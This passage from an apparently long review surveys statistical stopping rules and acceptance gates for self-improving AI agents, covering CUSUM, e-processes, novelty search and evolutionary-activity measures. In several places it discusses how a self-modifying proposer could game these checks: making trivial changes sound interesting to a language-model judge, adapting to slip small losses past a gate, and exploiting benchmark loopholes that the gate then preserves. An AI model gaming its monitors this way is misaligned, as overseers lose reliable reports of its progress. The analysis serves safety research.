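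The OMNI experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The tasks included 15 that the researchers considered interesting, such as collecting wood, 90 boring variations, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. OMNI measured learning progress as the gap between a recent success rate and a slower-moving average of it, then multiplied the weight of any task that GPT-3 classified as boring by 0.001. Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned at a success rate of 20%.

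| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgment | 14 | 82 |

The agent that mostly ignored the boring tasks learned more of them than the agent that practised them, presumably because the boring tasks required the same skills as the interesting ones. GPT-3 did almost as well as a filter that was given the researchers' classification. But most of the boring tasks differed from the interesting ones only in a number, and spotting that is easier than recognising a promising change to an agent's code. Two further tests, which used combinations of tasks and synonyms for them, had similar results.

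OMNI's measure would need adjustment before it could serve as a stopping rule. It uses the absolute difference between the two success rates, so a skill that the agent is losing gets extra practice. This is sensible for choosing tasks, but in a stopping rule, steady forgetting would count as progress.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor, uses the judge more as a filter. After the system generates a task, a language model compares it with the most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. A mistaken rejection is a false halt, because the task never enters the archive and later tasks cannot build on it.

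Such judges' accuracy on human work does not reliably predict their accuracy on machine-made work. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's ratings of mathematics problems with those of language models. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems were not significantly better than the others on problems written by language models. The comparison covered few models and could have missed a moderate relationship, but the result is a reason to test a judge on the system's own output. The judge's rating is also a proxy score, so a proposer that optimises against it may learn to make trivial changes sound interesting, the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues find in formulas.

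### Information that improves performance

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies (rules for choosing actions) without ever performing better. Sigaud and colleagues had acknowledged that their own definition allows this. Zhu and Van Roy rule it out by counting only the information that a given level of performance requires.

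They work with bandits, a simple class of problems named after slot machines. In each round the agent chooses an action *A* and receives a noisy reward, whose average depends on the action and on unknown facts θ. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is

*B*<sub>ρ</sub> = the minimum of *I*(θ; *A*) over all ways of choosing *A* whose expected reward is at least ρ

where *I*(θ; *A*), the mutual information, measures how much the choice of action depends on the facts. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no exact minimum.) With eight levers, for example, the bit-equivalent can never exceed three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any lever. Further pulls may reveal the payoffs to more decimal places, but that information can't take the agent beyond the best lever.

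An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first *T* rounds, grows at least in proportion to *T*. The eight levers fail this test. An endless supply of new options is not enough to pass it, because with infinitely many levers whose payoffs are independent, the average grows no faster than the logarithm of *T*.

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does pass, the "insatiable" bandit. It amounts to an endless row of switches, and in each round the agent may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch adds its own fixed value to the reward. The values come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% of the switches help. The agent can always earn more by finding out which further switches are worth turning on. How it widens its search is decisive:

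- An agent that considers only the first *M* switches can never exceed *M* bits. It improves for a while and then stays on a plateau.
- Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a random guess that fits the evidence and acts as if it were true. With the whole row in play, every guess makes infinitely many untested switches look helpful, so there is no best action. If a limit restricts the method to part of the row, its expected reward falls without bound as the limit rises.
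- Thompson sampling over a gradually growing part of the row achieves open-ended learning, given a suitable schedule. The agent adds switches slowly enough to learn about them from the data it collects.

The second agent fails because its exploration gets too far ahead of the evidence. The third agent avoids this failure only because its designer supplies the schedule, and Zhu and Van Roy think this reliance could make such agents fragile in practice.

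In one variant of the insatiable bandit, the reward is either 0 or 1, and the total value of the chosen switches sets the probability of a 1. This environment is also open-ended, even though the average reward can never exceed 1. As the success rate approaches 1, each gain becomes smaller while the information behind it keeps growing. Scores on a benchmark with a maximum of 100% could similarly appear to plateau while the system was still learning something useful.

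Applying the definition to a self-improving system would take further work. It covers only bandits, where an agent's actions don't change the environment, and Zhu and Van Roy leave the extension to changing environments for future research. It also classifies environments by what some agent could achieve in the long run, whereas a stopping rule has to evaluate one particular agent after a finite number of rounds.

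The definition excludes the coin-toss file, since no action gets more reward by depending on the tosses. It still allows harm, because it takes the stated reward as given, as a Gödel machine's proof does. On a benchmark with endless score-raising loopholes, knowledge of the loopholes would count as useful information.

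## Change-detection theory and the cost of each error

Any measure of progress fluctuates, so a stopping rule needs a threshold for when a fall is too large or too long to be chance. Factory engineers have the same problem, and change-detection theory grew out of charts that Walter Shewhart designed in the 1920s to detect when a production process had gone wrong. In the simplest version of the problem, a stream of measurements follows one probability distribution until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The theory gives the shortest delay in detecting the change that any rule can achieve for a given rate of false alarms.

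### The cumulative-sum test

The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, present it as a running total that starts at zero. After each measurement *x*, the software does three things:

1. It calculates the log-likelihood ratio *z* = ln(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)). Here *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the probability density of the measurement if nothing has changed, and *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is its density after a change. A positive *z* is evidence of a change.
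2. It adds *z* to the total and resets the total to zero if it has become negative.
3. It raises an alarm if the total has reached a threshold *h*.

Without the reset, a thousand good measurements would build up a large negative total, and a real failure would have to cancel all of it before the alarm sounded.

Suppose a system's score usually has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the designer wants to catch a drop of one standard deviation in the mean. For a normal distribution, *z* is −*x* − 0.5. In this invented sequence, the drop happens just before step 4.

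| Step | Score *x* | *z* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds at step 7, after four measurements from the worse system. The time between a real change and the alarm is the detection delay. A threshold of 2 would have cut the delay to three steps but caused more false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean time between them when nothing has gone wrong.

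In *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in what sense CUSUM is optimal. For a given average run length, no rule has the shortest expected delay for every possible moment of change. In 1971 Gary Lorden therefore judged each rule by its worst case, in which the timing of the change and the measurements before it make the expected delay as long as possible. He proved that when false alarms are very rare, no rule's worst-case delay is shorter than CUSUM's by more than a negligible fraction. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard at any tolerated rate of false alarms. Both results assume independent measurements and known distributions before and after the change.

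### Why subtle drift is expensive to catch

To a first approximation,

detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / *D*

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence of change that one measurement provides once the change has happened. The threshold has to be about ln(average run length), because the chance that luck alone carries the total from zero to *h* before the next reset is at most *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>. After a change, the total climbs by *D* per step on average, so it needs about *h*/*D* steps to reach the threshold.

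For a score with a standard deviation of 1, a drop of δ gives *D* = δ²/2. If the designer allows one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the logarithm is ln(10,000) = 9.21. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so a drop of 1 takes about 9.21/0.5 = 18 steps to catch, and a drop of 0.2 takes about 9.21/0.02 = 460.

The formula overestimates the detection delay for small drops. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computes the delays for four sizes of change. The figure below for a change of 0.2 comes instead from an approximation by David Siegmund, which agrees with the paper's result for 0.1.

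| Drop, in standard deviations | Delay by the formula | More accurate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 460 | about 217 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 184,207 | 5,637 |

The discrepancy arises because the running total in a test for a small drop changes in small increments. It takes many steps to rise from zero and return, so false alarms are rarer than the formula assumes and a lower threshold is enough. Subtle drift is still slow to detect. A drop of 0.2 takes almost 15 times as long to detect as a drop of 1. For a drop of 0.01, the average wait for a true alarm is more than half the wait for a false one, so an alarm is weak evidence that anything has changed.

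These delays are long compared with real runs. Robeyns and colleagues ran their coding agent for 15 rounds, and chance alone gave its repair score a standard deviation of up to seven points. A CUSUM test at this setting would typically need the whole run to catch a lasting seven-point drop. Accepting a false alarm every 100 rounds instead would reduce the delay to about six rounds.

Testing each version on more problems makes the drop larger relative to the noise. With 25 times as many problems, the standard deviation is a fifth as large, so a drop of 0.2 standard deviations becomes a drop of 1. By the formula, the delay falls from 460 rounds to about 18, but the total number of test problems is the same because each round uses 25 times as many.

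Sudden large failures are much easier to detect. In Moustakides and colleagues' figures, reducing false alarms from one per 1,000 steps to one per 10,000 adds fewer than five steps to the detection delay for a drop of one standard deviation, but 362 steps for a drop of 0.1 standard deviations.

Designers rarely know in advance how large a drop will be. Wang and Xie describe several ways to handle this, such as running tests for different sizes in parallel or estimating the size from recent data. A single test can miss a drop much smaller than the one it was built for. If the designer tunes it to a drop of 1 and the real drop is *s*, the total changes by *s* − 0.5 per step on average. A lasting drop of 0.4 therefore makes the total tend downwards, and the alarm sounds only after a chance run of unusually bad results.

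### When a halt is worth its cost

An alarm makes a failure more likely but doesn't settle whether to halt. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the current change is harmful. Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false halt and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed failure. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>M</sub>, and halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>F</sub>. Halting is cheaper when

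*p* > *C*<sub>F</sub> / (*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>)

Suppose that 1% of updates are harmful. A test catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. A false halt costs 2 days of work and a missed failure costs 50. Out of 10,000 updates:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not harmful | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

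If the system halts at every alarm, 495 of the 585 halts, or about 85%, are false. The test is still worth keeping, though engineers who saw this record might switch it off. The probability of harm after an alarm is 15.4%, well above the threshold of 2/52, or 3.8%. The false halts waste 990 days, while the 90 correct ones save 4,500. In this example, halting is worthwhile as long as a false halt wastes less than about nine days, so a rough estimate of that time is enough.

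The share of false halts is high mostly because only 1% of updates are harmful. Failures can be far more common. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, almost half of the updates that a simple gate accepted were inferior. If failures were that common here, only about 6% of the same test's alarms would be false.

The costs can change the decision even when the test and the base rate stay the same:

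| Situation | *C*<sub>F</sub> (days) | *C*<sub>M</sub> (days) | Halt if *p* exceeds | After an alarm (*p* = 15.4%) | After no alarm (*p* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 50 | 3.8% | Halt | Continue |
| A halt is cheap to undo | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% | Halt | Continue |
| A halt ends a promising line of descent | 20 | 50 | 28.6% | Continue | Continue |
| Rollback repairs most of the damage | 2 | 5 | 28.6% | Continue | Continue |
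| The failure is irreversible | 2 | 5,000 | 0.04% | Halt | Halt |

When a halt is easy to undo, even weak evidence justifies one, so the designer should make the test more sensitive and accept more false alarms. When a failure is irreversible, even a clean test result isn't reassuring enough, because the 0.1% chance that the test missed something exceeds the threshold for halting. The rule would then halt every update. In this example, that happens once the loss from a failure exceeds about 1,900 days. Before allowing any updates, the designer then needs a much better test or a way to make the failure reversible.

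When one alarm is too weak to justify a halt, a second test can help. If its errors are independent of the first test's, a second alarm raises the probability of harm from 15% to 77%, which is enough to justify a halt in every row of the table. Rerunning the same benchmark problems wouldn't provide that independence, because a misleading problem would probably mislead both times.

The same losses determine how often a continuous monitor should raise false alarms. Suppose that a failure that shifts the monitored measure by one standard deviation begins once in 1,000 steps on average, that each step before its detection loses a day, and that a false halt loses two days. With the detection delays from Moustakides and colleagues, the total loss per 1,000 steps is about 26 days with a false alarm every 100 steps, 12 days with one every 1,000, and 15 days with one every 10,000. Going from one false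 alarm every 1,000 steps to one every 10,000 loses more time to late detection than it saves on false halts.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A gate that tests candidates one at a time must limit the chance of accepting a worthless one. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate does this if the designer fixes the number of test problems beforehand and checks the result once. If the software checks after every problem and stops at the first significant result, the error rate climbs above 5%, and with unlimited checking it approaches 100%. Wu and colleagues warn that collecting more data after a failed test also raises the error rate. Sengupta (2026) argues in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that a self-evolving agent's tests must remain valid under continuous checking because the agent inspects its own statistics every round.

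An e-process meets this requirement. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains it as a betting game. The gate runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate for each remaining problem. If the candidate succeeded, the gate's wealth grows by half; otherwise it halves. The gate accepts the candidate if its wealth ever reaches 20.

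If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth in such a game ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit covers the whole game, so the gate can check after every problem and stop at any point. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, since they bring wealth to 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 25.6.

The size of the bet affects which improvements the gate accepts. If each bet is half the current wealth, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the problems on which the two differ. The gate will therefore usually reject a candidate that wins 60%, even though it is a real improvement. Smaller bets would eventually detect it, but they would take longer to detect large improvements. Wu and colleagues avoid choosing a single size by splitting the initial wealth among several.

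A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It gives an interval after each observation, and a 95% sequence has a 95% chance that all its intervals contain the true value. A system could halt once the whole interval for the change in its score is below zero, and the interval would also indicate how large the loss might be.

These tests are closely related to CUSUM. Lorden's proof starts a new one-sided test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does. If each test has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length is at least 10,000 steps. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds change detectors from e-processes, without assuming a particular family of distributions for the data.

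ZayxShawn compared the betting gate with a greedy gate on small language-model agents that edited their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. The greedy gate kept every edit that raised the score on 40 reused problems. When no large improvement was available, it still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and a check on fresh problems classified 72–100% of them as no better than what they replaced. The betting gate accepted fewer than one edit per run. In another experiment, the proposer could remove a harmful instruction for a true gain of about 18 points. The betting gate gained 14 points on average, while the greedy gate gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful edits. The study used only three to five runs per setting, but the difference in the number of accepted edits is too large to be chance.

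The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. In a run of 99 worthless proposals, as many as AIDE² made, this gate could accept about five. Wu and colleagues apply the 5% limit to the whole run. One of their schedules allows test number *k* an error rate of 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)], and these rates never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts. The first candidate must raise the gate's wealth to 40, and the 99th must raise it to 198,000. If the gate bets half its current wealth each time, the first needs 10 straight wins and the last needs 31.

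Gao and colleagues ran these gates, together with their own, for 30 rounds in each of six combinations of benchmark and model. Their own gate limits the expected share of accepted updates that are seriously harmful. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

| Gate | Improvements accepted | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51% | 46% | 23.6 |
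| ZayxShawn's | 8% | 1% | 22.4 |
| Gao and colleagues' | 14% | 3% | 24.8 |
| Wu and colleagues', first version | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues', second version | 0.6% | 0% | 2.8 |

Gao and colleagues' gate rejected about six of every seven improvements and still finished slightly ahead of the greedy gate, 24.8 to 23.6. That gap is too small to rank the two, and the greedy gate gained more in two of the six combinations. A false halt that rejects only one update evidently does little harm when the proposer keeps producing others. But Wu and colleagues' gates were so strict that the system barely improved, a far greater loss than the greedy gate's mistakes caused.

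Gao and colleagues achieved their higher acceptance rate partly by tolerating losses. Their guarantee covers only updates that lower the score by 10 points or more, so smaller losses could accumulate without violating it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of deterioration in medical prediction models, where it was called "bio-creep". It hardly occurred in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the average worst fall was at most 0.27 points in any combination.

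### What self-improvement breaks

Change detection needs a description of the unchanged system, but a self-improving system is supposed to change. If the baseline stays fixed, a system that gains one standard deviation and later loses it will look normal, because its scores are back where they started. Updating the baseline after every accepted change fixes this but hides slow decline. Ten losses of 0.1 standard deviations add up to a full standard deviation, but each one alone would take hundreds of steps to detect. The remedy is to compare the current version with old versions from the archive, which is similar to the longer tests that Moser and colleagues suggest.

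Some changes are expected and harmless. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes an image classifier that receives darker pictures at night. A strict test that compared each night's pictures with the full training set would raise an alarm at every step. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest letting the operator declare such factors in advance, so that the test ignores differences these factors explain. This works for nightfall, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a useful self-modification might change an agent's behaviour.

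A second difficulty is that the observations depend on one another. CUSUM adds up measurements as if each were independent evidence. Suppose it is set to detect a drop of 1, with a threshold of 7.36 that gives one false alarm per 10,000 independent steps. A reading of −2 adds 1.5 to the total, and readings that low occur by chance about once in 44 steps. If five successive versions share most of their code and repeat the same unlucky result, the total reaches 7.5 and triggers a false alarm. Dependence can also make alarms too rare. Cobb and Van Looveren found that when detectors repeatedly tested overlapping windows of data, a common way of setting the threshold produced false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the intended limit, which made real changes harder to detect.

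E-processes tolerate dependence if each bet is fair given everything that came before. Reusing test problems can violate this condition because earlier results help shape later candidates. Gao and colleagues subtract an allowance for this reuse. Without the allowance, 23% of accepted updates on one benchmark were not improvements. The share was 10% with their default setting and zero with a stricter one. They have no way to determine the right allowance from the data.

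The system may also adapt to the test. Lorden's worst case covers any history before the change, but it assumes a fixed, known distribution afterwards, and a proposer that learns from past verdicts can keep changing its behaviour. This can happen even if the proposer doesn't understand the test. A gate that blocks large losses and passes small ones will, over many rounds, select for small ones, such as the drop of 0.4 that a CUSUM test tuned to a drop of 1 tends to miss.

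Sengupta emphasises that breaking the assumptions behind a guarantee removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the system will fail. Research on models that influence their own future data shows that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining stabilises if each update changes the data only slightly. Sengupta's agent therefore changes only a small steering component and the software surrounding its language model, not the model itself, which makes the size of each change easier to measure. The agent may write its own tests to guide its search for software repairs, but the tests that measure its final performance never guide the search. The design includes a statistical gate for changes to the surrounding software, but Sengupta left it out of the live software-repair experiments because it took too long to run.

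## Experiments with simulated evolution

A statistical test can establish that a new version scores worse than the old one, but it cannot predict whether something better will descend from it. Researchers who simulate evolution can find out, because their simulations need little enough computation that they can run them until the descendants appear. The software keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies of some of them and repeats the process, sometimes producing hundreds of thousands of candidates.

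### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a method that chooses parents for how unusually they behave and ignores how well they perform. The method, novelty search, keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

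ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>k</sub>)] / *k*

Here μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub> are the k nearest neighbours. Candidates with high novelty reproduce, and any candidate whose novelty exceeds a set threshold also enters the archive. The designer has to decide what counts as behaviour and how to measure distance.

In the main experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot's behaviour was its position when time ran out, and the distance between two behaviours was the squared straight-line distance between the two positions. If *k* is 3, a robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 5, 6 and 7 units from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of about 37, even if the corridor leads away from the goal.

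For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a reward for ending close to the goal, and again with parents chosen at random. They used two mazes with dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, the search has to explore places much farther from the goal before it can find a route. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Basis for choosing parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
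|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, the paper gives three successes in one place and four in another for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the goal-driven search about 56,000.

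A second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, gave a smaller difference. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 metres for a search that rewarded distance. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. A search that rewards distance tends to refine falling forwards, because a fall covers some ground.

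### When the score stops rising

A rule that ended a goal-driven run in the hard maze once its best score stopped rising would have lost little, because at most four of the 40 runs ever reached the goal. The same rule could cause a false halt in a novelty-driven run. After one robot stops in the dead end nearest the goal, the best score can't rise until another robot gets most of the way along the longer route. Meanwhile, the archive keeps filling with new places, including some on that route.

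The meaning of a plateau therefore depends on how the system chooses what to build on. A system that builds only on its best scorer may get stuck on a problem it could otherwise solve. In the hard maze, the same algorithm went from three successes to 39 when Lehman and Stanley changed only the reward. Changing how the system picks parents is worth trying before ending the run.

A stopping rule needs a record of behaviour as well as scores to detect that a search is still moving. Lehman and Stanley tried a version of novelty search based only on scores, which rewarded unusual ones, high or low. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance from the goal but in different corridors had identical scores, so the search could fail to reward a robot that had reached a promising new corridor.

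The record of behaviour can be fairly rough. When the software noted only which square of a grid the robot ended in, performance hardly suffered unless the grid was as coarse as four by four. Even then the search succeeded, though it took about three times as long. The record can also be short, since an archive limited to the latest 250 entries worked as well as an unlimited one.

Lehman and Stanley deliberately chose deceptive mazes, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. Novelty search also still needs the objective, since the software has to check whether each robot has reached the goal to determine when to end the search. An open-ended system has no such check. Without it, novelty search in a maze would keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places, even after the differences were no longer interesting.

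### When novelty is too easy

When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, not significantly more than the goal-driven search's two. A robot that got outside could earn a reward by wandering off in a slightly different direction from earlier robots, without learning anything about the maze.

A large space of possible behaviours does not always cause this problem. In another test, with the maze enclosed again, the software described each robot by 200 positions along its path (400 numbers) instead of just the last one. This allowed a vast number of possible behaviours, yet the search solved the maze about as fast as before. Lehman and Stanley suggest that it helped to start with very small neural networks, which can produce only simple behaviours, and to enlarge them gradually. The unenclosed maze was different because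 a robot could keep doing new things there without learning to do anything harder.

*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple model by Arend Hintze that produces new entities indefinitely, though they are all statistically very similar. A rule that let a run continue as long as it produced something new would never stop that model. A coding agent also has many ways to produce trivial novelty, such as renaming variables or rewording its prompt.

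One remedy is a minimal criterion, a requirement that every candidate must meet before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. In the unenclosed maze, the criterion might be that the robot ends up inside the walls. For a coding agent, it might be that the new version still runs and passes some basic tests. Such a criterion allows changes that bring no gain yet, which would be rejected if each new version had to score higher than the current one.

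A simulated world called Flow-Lenia provides some evidence about the effect of such a requirement. Matter flows across a grid and gathers into moving patterns that resemble microscopic creatures. It carries numerical parameters that influence how it moves and act as genes. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, compared the ordinary world with one where creatures steadily lost mass and had to eat food or absorb other creatures to persist, a need they describe as a minimal criterion. The variety of parameters rose faster at first in the world with food but soon levelled off, while in the ordinary world it grew steadily. The requirement may have narrowed what could survive, but the total amount of matter also varied in the world with food, so the comparison doesn't isolate the requirement's effect.

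Quality-diversity search is another remedy. It divides possible behaviours into regions and keeps an archive of the best candidate found in each. A mediocre candidate survives if it is the best in its region, so the search can build on it later. Trivial variations compete for the same place in the archive, so they cannot fill it. Some coding agents also keep archives to preserve versions that a single ranking would discard.

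Rewarding quality and novelty together has drawbacks as well as benefits. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze experiment, rewarding novelty alone produced a solution fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, used a broader method that includes quality-diversity search as a special case. Their software measured seven properties of each simulated world. It repeatedly picked a random target for those measurements, took the archived world closest to the target, altered its parameters and ran the result. With each measurement divided into five ranges, the method found worlds in 576 of the possible combinations of ranges, compared with 205 for random sampling. Its coverage rose sharply around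 the 6,000th trial, when it found parameters that produced much more variety. Any earlier estimate of how much was left to find would have been too low.

This result measures variety, not usefulness. It suggests that an archive can keep a search moving into new regions, but a person still had to look through the worlds and decide which were interesting.

### Subtracting the effect of luck

Bedau and Packard (1996) define evolutionary activity as the rate at which a population absorbs useful genetic innovations. The statistics based on this idea score each component, such as a gene or species, by how common it is and how long it lasts. But a useless component can also last a long time through neutral drift. In 1998, Bedau and colleagues therefore added a neutral shadow model, a copy of the simulation that matches the original as closely as possible but has selection switched off. Anything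 that persists in the copy does so by luck, so only activity above the copy's level counts as adaptive.

Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, applied the method to EcoLab, a simulated ecology whose species compete and mutate. At each step, the software calculates how much every population changes and applies the same changes, in random order, to a set of shadow species. If three species change by +6, −4 and +1, their shadows receive those three numbers shuffled. In the long run, each shadow behaves like an average species, while a well-adapted species keeps growing and outgrows its shadow. At each step when a species' population is larger than its shadow's, its activity increases by the difference.

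Standish needed a threshold of activity above which to count a new species as successful. Other EcoLab studies had arbitrarily used 10. He found that the distributions of activity in the real ecology and the shadow were nearly equal between 10 and 50, and that a species' activity was very likely to reflect adaptation only above 50. A threshold of 10 would therefore have included many species whose activity chance could explain equally well.

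Standish also varied the mutation rate, which produced three kinds of behaviour:

| Mutation rate | Average accumulated activity | New successful species |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Grows without limit | None |
| Intermediate | Stays within limits | Keep appearing |
| High | Almost none | Almost none |

With little mutation, the ecology soon settled into a fixed set of species, which went on accumulating activity simply by surviving. With too much mutation, species came and went before any could become established. Accumulated activity was therefore greatest in the ecology where nothing new was happening. If a monitor credited an agent's changes for every round they survived, its readings could keep rising after improvement had ended, so it would also have to count new successes.

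Bedau's classification has a further category, in which diversity grows without limit and new adaptations keep appearing. When Standish wrote, the fossil record met this standard but no artificial system did. An artificial world called Geb later met it, but Lehman and Stanley judge Geb less diverse and complex than nature. Meeting the standard is therefore weak evidence that a system will keep producing important innovations.

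A more serious limitation for self-improving systems is that the shadow model can show that selection favours some changes, but not that those changes serve the true objective. If an agent found a loophole that raised its benchmark score, the gate would keep the exploit, and later versions would inherit it more reliably than chance could explain. A shadow model can therefore help identify neutral drift, but proxy gaming would look adaptive.

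### Counting only rapid spread

Droop and Hickinbotham proposed a measure in 2012 that reduces the influence of neutral drift without running a copy. Michel and colleagues applied it to Flow-Lenia. Let *p*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) be the share of all matter that carries parameter set *i* at time *t*. Then

EA = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> Δ<sub>i</sub>(*t*)

where Δ<sub>i</sub>(*t*) = [*p*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>i</sub>(*t* − 1)]² if the share has risen, and 0 otherwise.

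Squaring gives large rises much more weight than small ones. A rise of 10 percentage points contributes 0.1², or 0.01, while a thousand separate rises of 0.1 points, as a share fluctuates at random, contribute only 0.001 in total. A component that stays equally common contributes nothing, so a frozen ecology can't build up a high score as it could in EcoLab. But the formula measures only how fast a share rises, so it would also count the large jumps that chance alone can produce in a small population.

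The result also depends on how often the software takes measurements. Suppose a parameter set's share rises steadily from 10% to 50% over 1,000 steps. If the software measures every 250 steps, it records four rises of 0.1, which contribute 0.04 in total. If it measures only once, at the end, it records a single rise of 0.4, which contributes 0.16. A rise and fall between two measurements contributes nothing.

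Michel and colleagues compared rules that determine which parameters survive when streams of matter meet. They measured activity at intervals of 250, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps. Longer intervals produced higher activity per measurement, but the ranking of the rules was the same at every interval. The measure can therefore be useful for comparisons, even though a threshold set for one interval would not suit another.

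The comparison also included a rule that produced plenty of novelty but almost no activity. It averaged the parameters of all the matter arriving in a cell. This created nearly as many distinct parameter sets as there were cells, but none of them spread. This world would have scored very highly on a simple count of new types.

Plantec and colleagues found that the non-neutral measure of activity was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the mutation rate, so four times as much mutation went with about half the activity. Worlds where creatures needed food, or where the software regularly removed matter and added new creatures, at first appeared more active than the ordinary world. But the researchers' version of the formula multiplies by total mass, which was not constant in those worlds. After they corrected for this by dividing by total mass, the ordinary world had the highest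 average activity.

Both Flow-Lenia studies treat any difference in parameters as a new species. Plantec and colleagues regard this as a limitation, because they often saw clusters of similar parameters change together, and a cluster may be a better unit. An agent's designer would also have to choose what to count as a component. Counting every edited line of code would treat a reworded comment as something new, while counting only whole tools could miss an important correction inside one.

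In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) add that a component's function can change while the component stays in place. Robeyns and colleagues' agent wrote tools that later versions could use for new purposes, and counting surviving tools would miss that kind of progress.

### Filters for lasting change

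The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, uses persistence to remove noise. It ignores lineages that have no living descendants after a chosen interval, since harmful variants have usually died out by then. As Packard and colleagues describe, the toolbox then estimates four kinds of potential:

- Change potential concerns whether the lasting part of the population continues to change.
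- Novelty potential concerns whether it includes types that have not appeared before.
- Complexity potential concerns how complex its members become.
- Ecological potential concerns how many different types coexist.

Measuring change, novelty and coexistence separately can distinguish populations that would look the same on a single score. For example, a population that alternates between two old types keeps changing but produces nothing new, while one that replaces each type with a slightly better version may produce new types with few of them existing at the same time.

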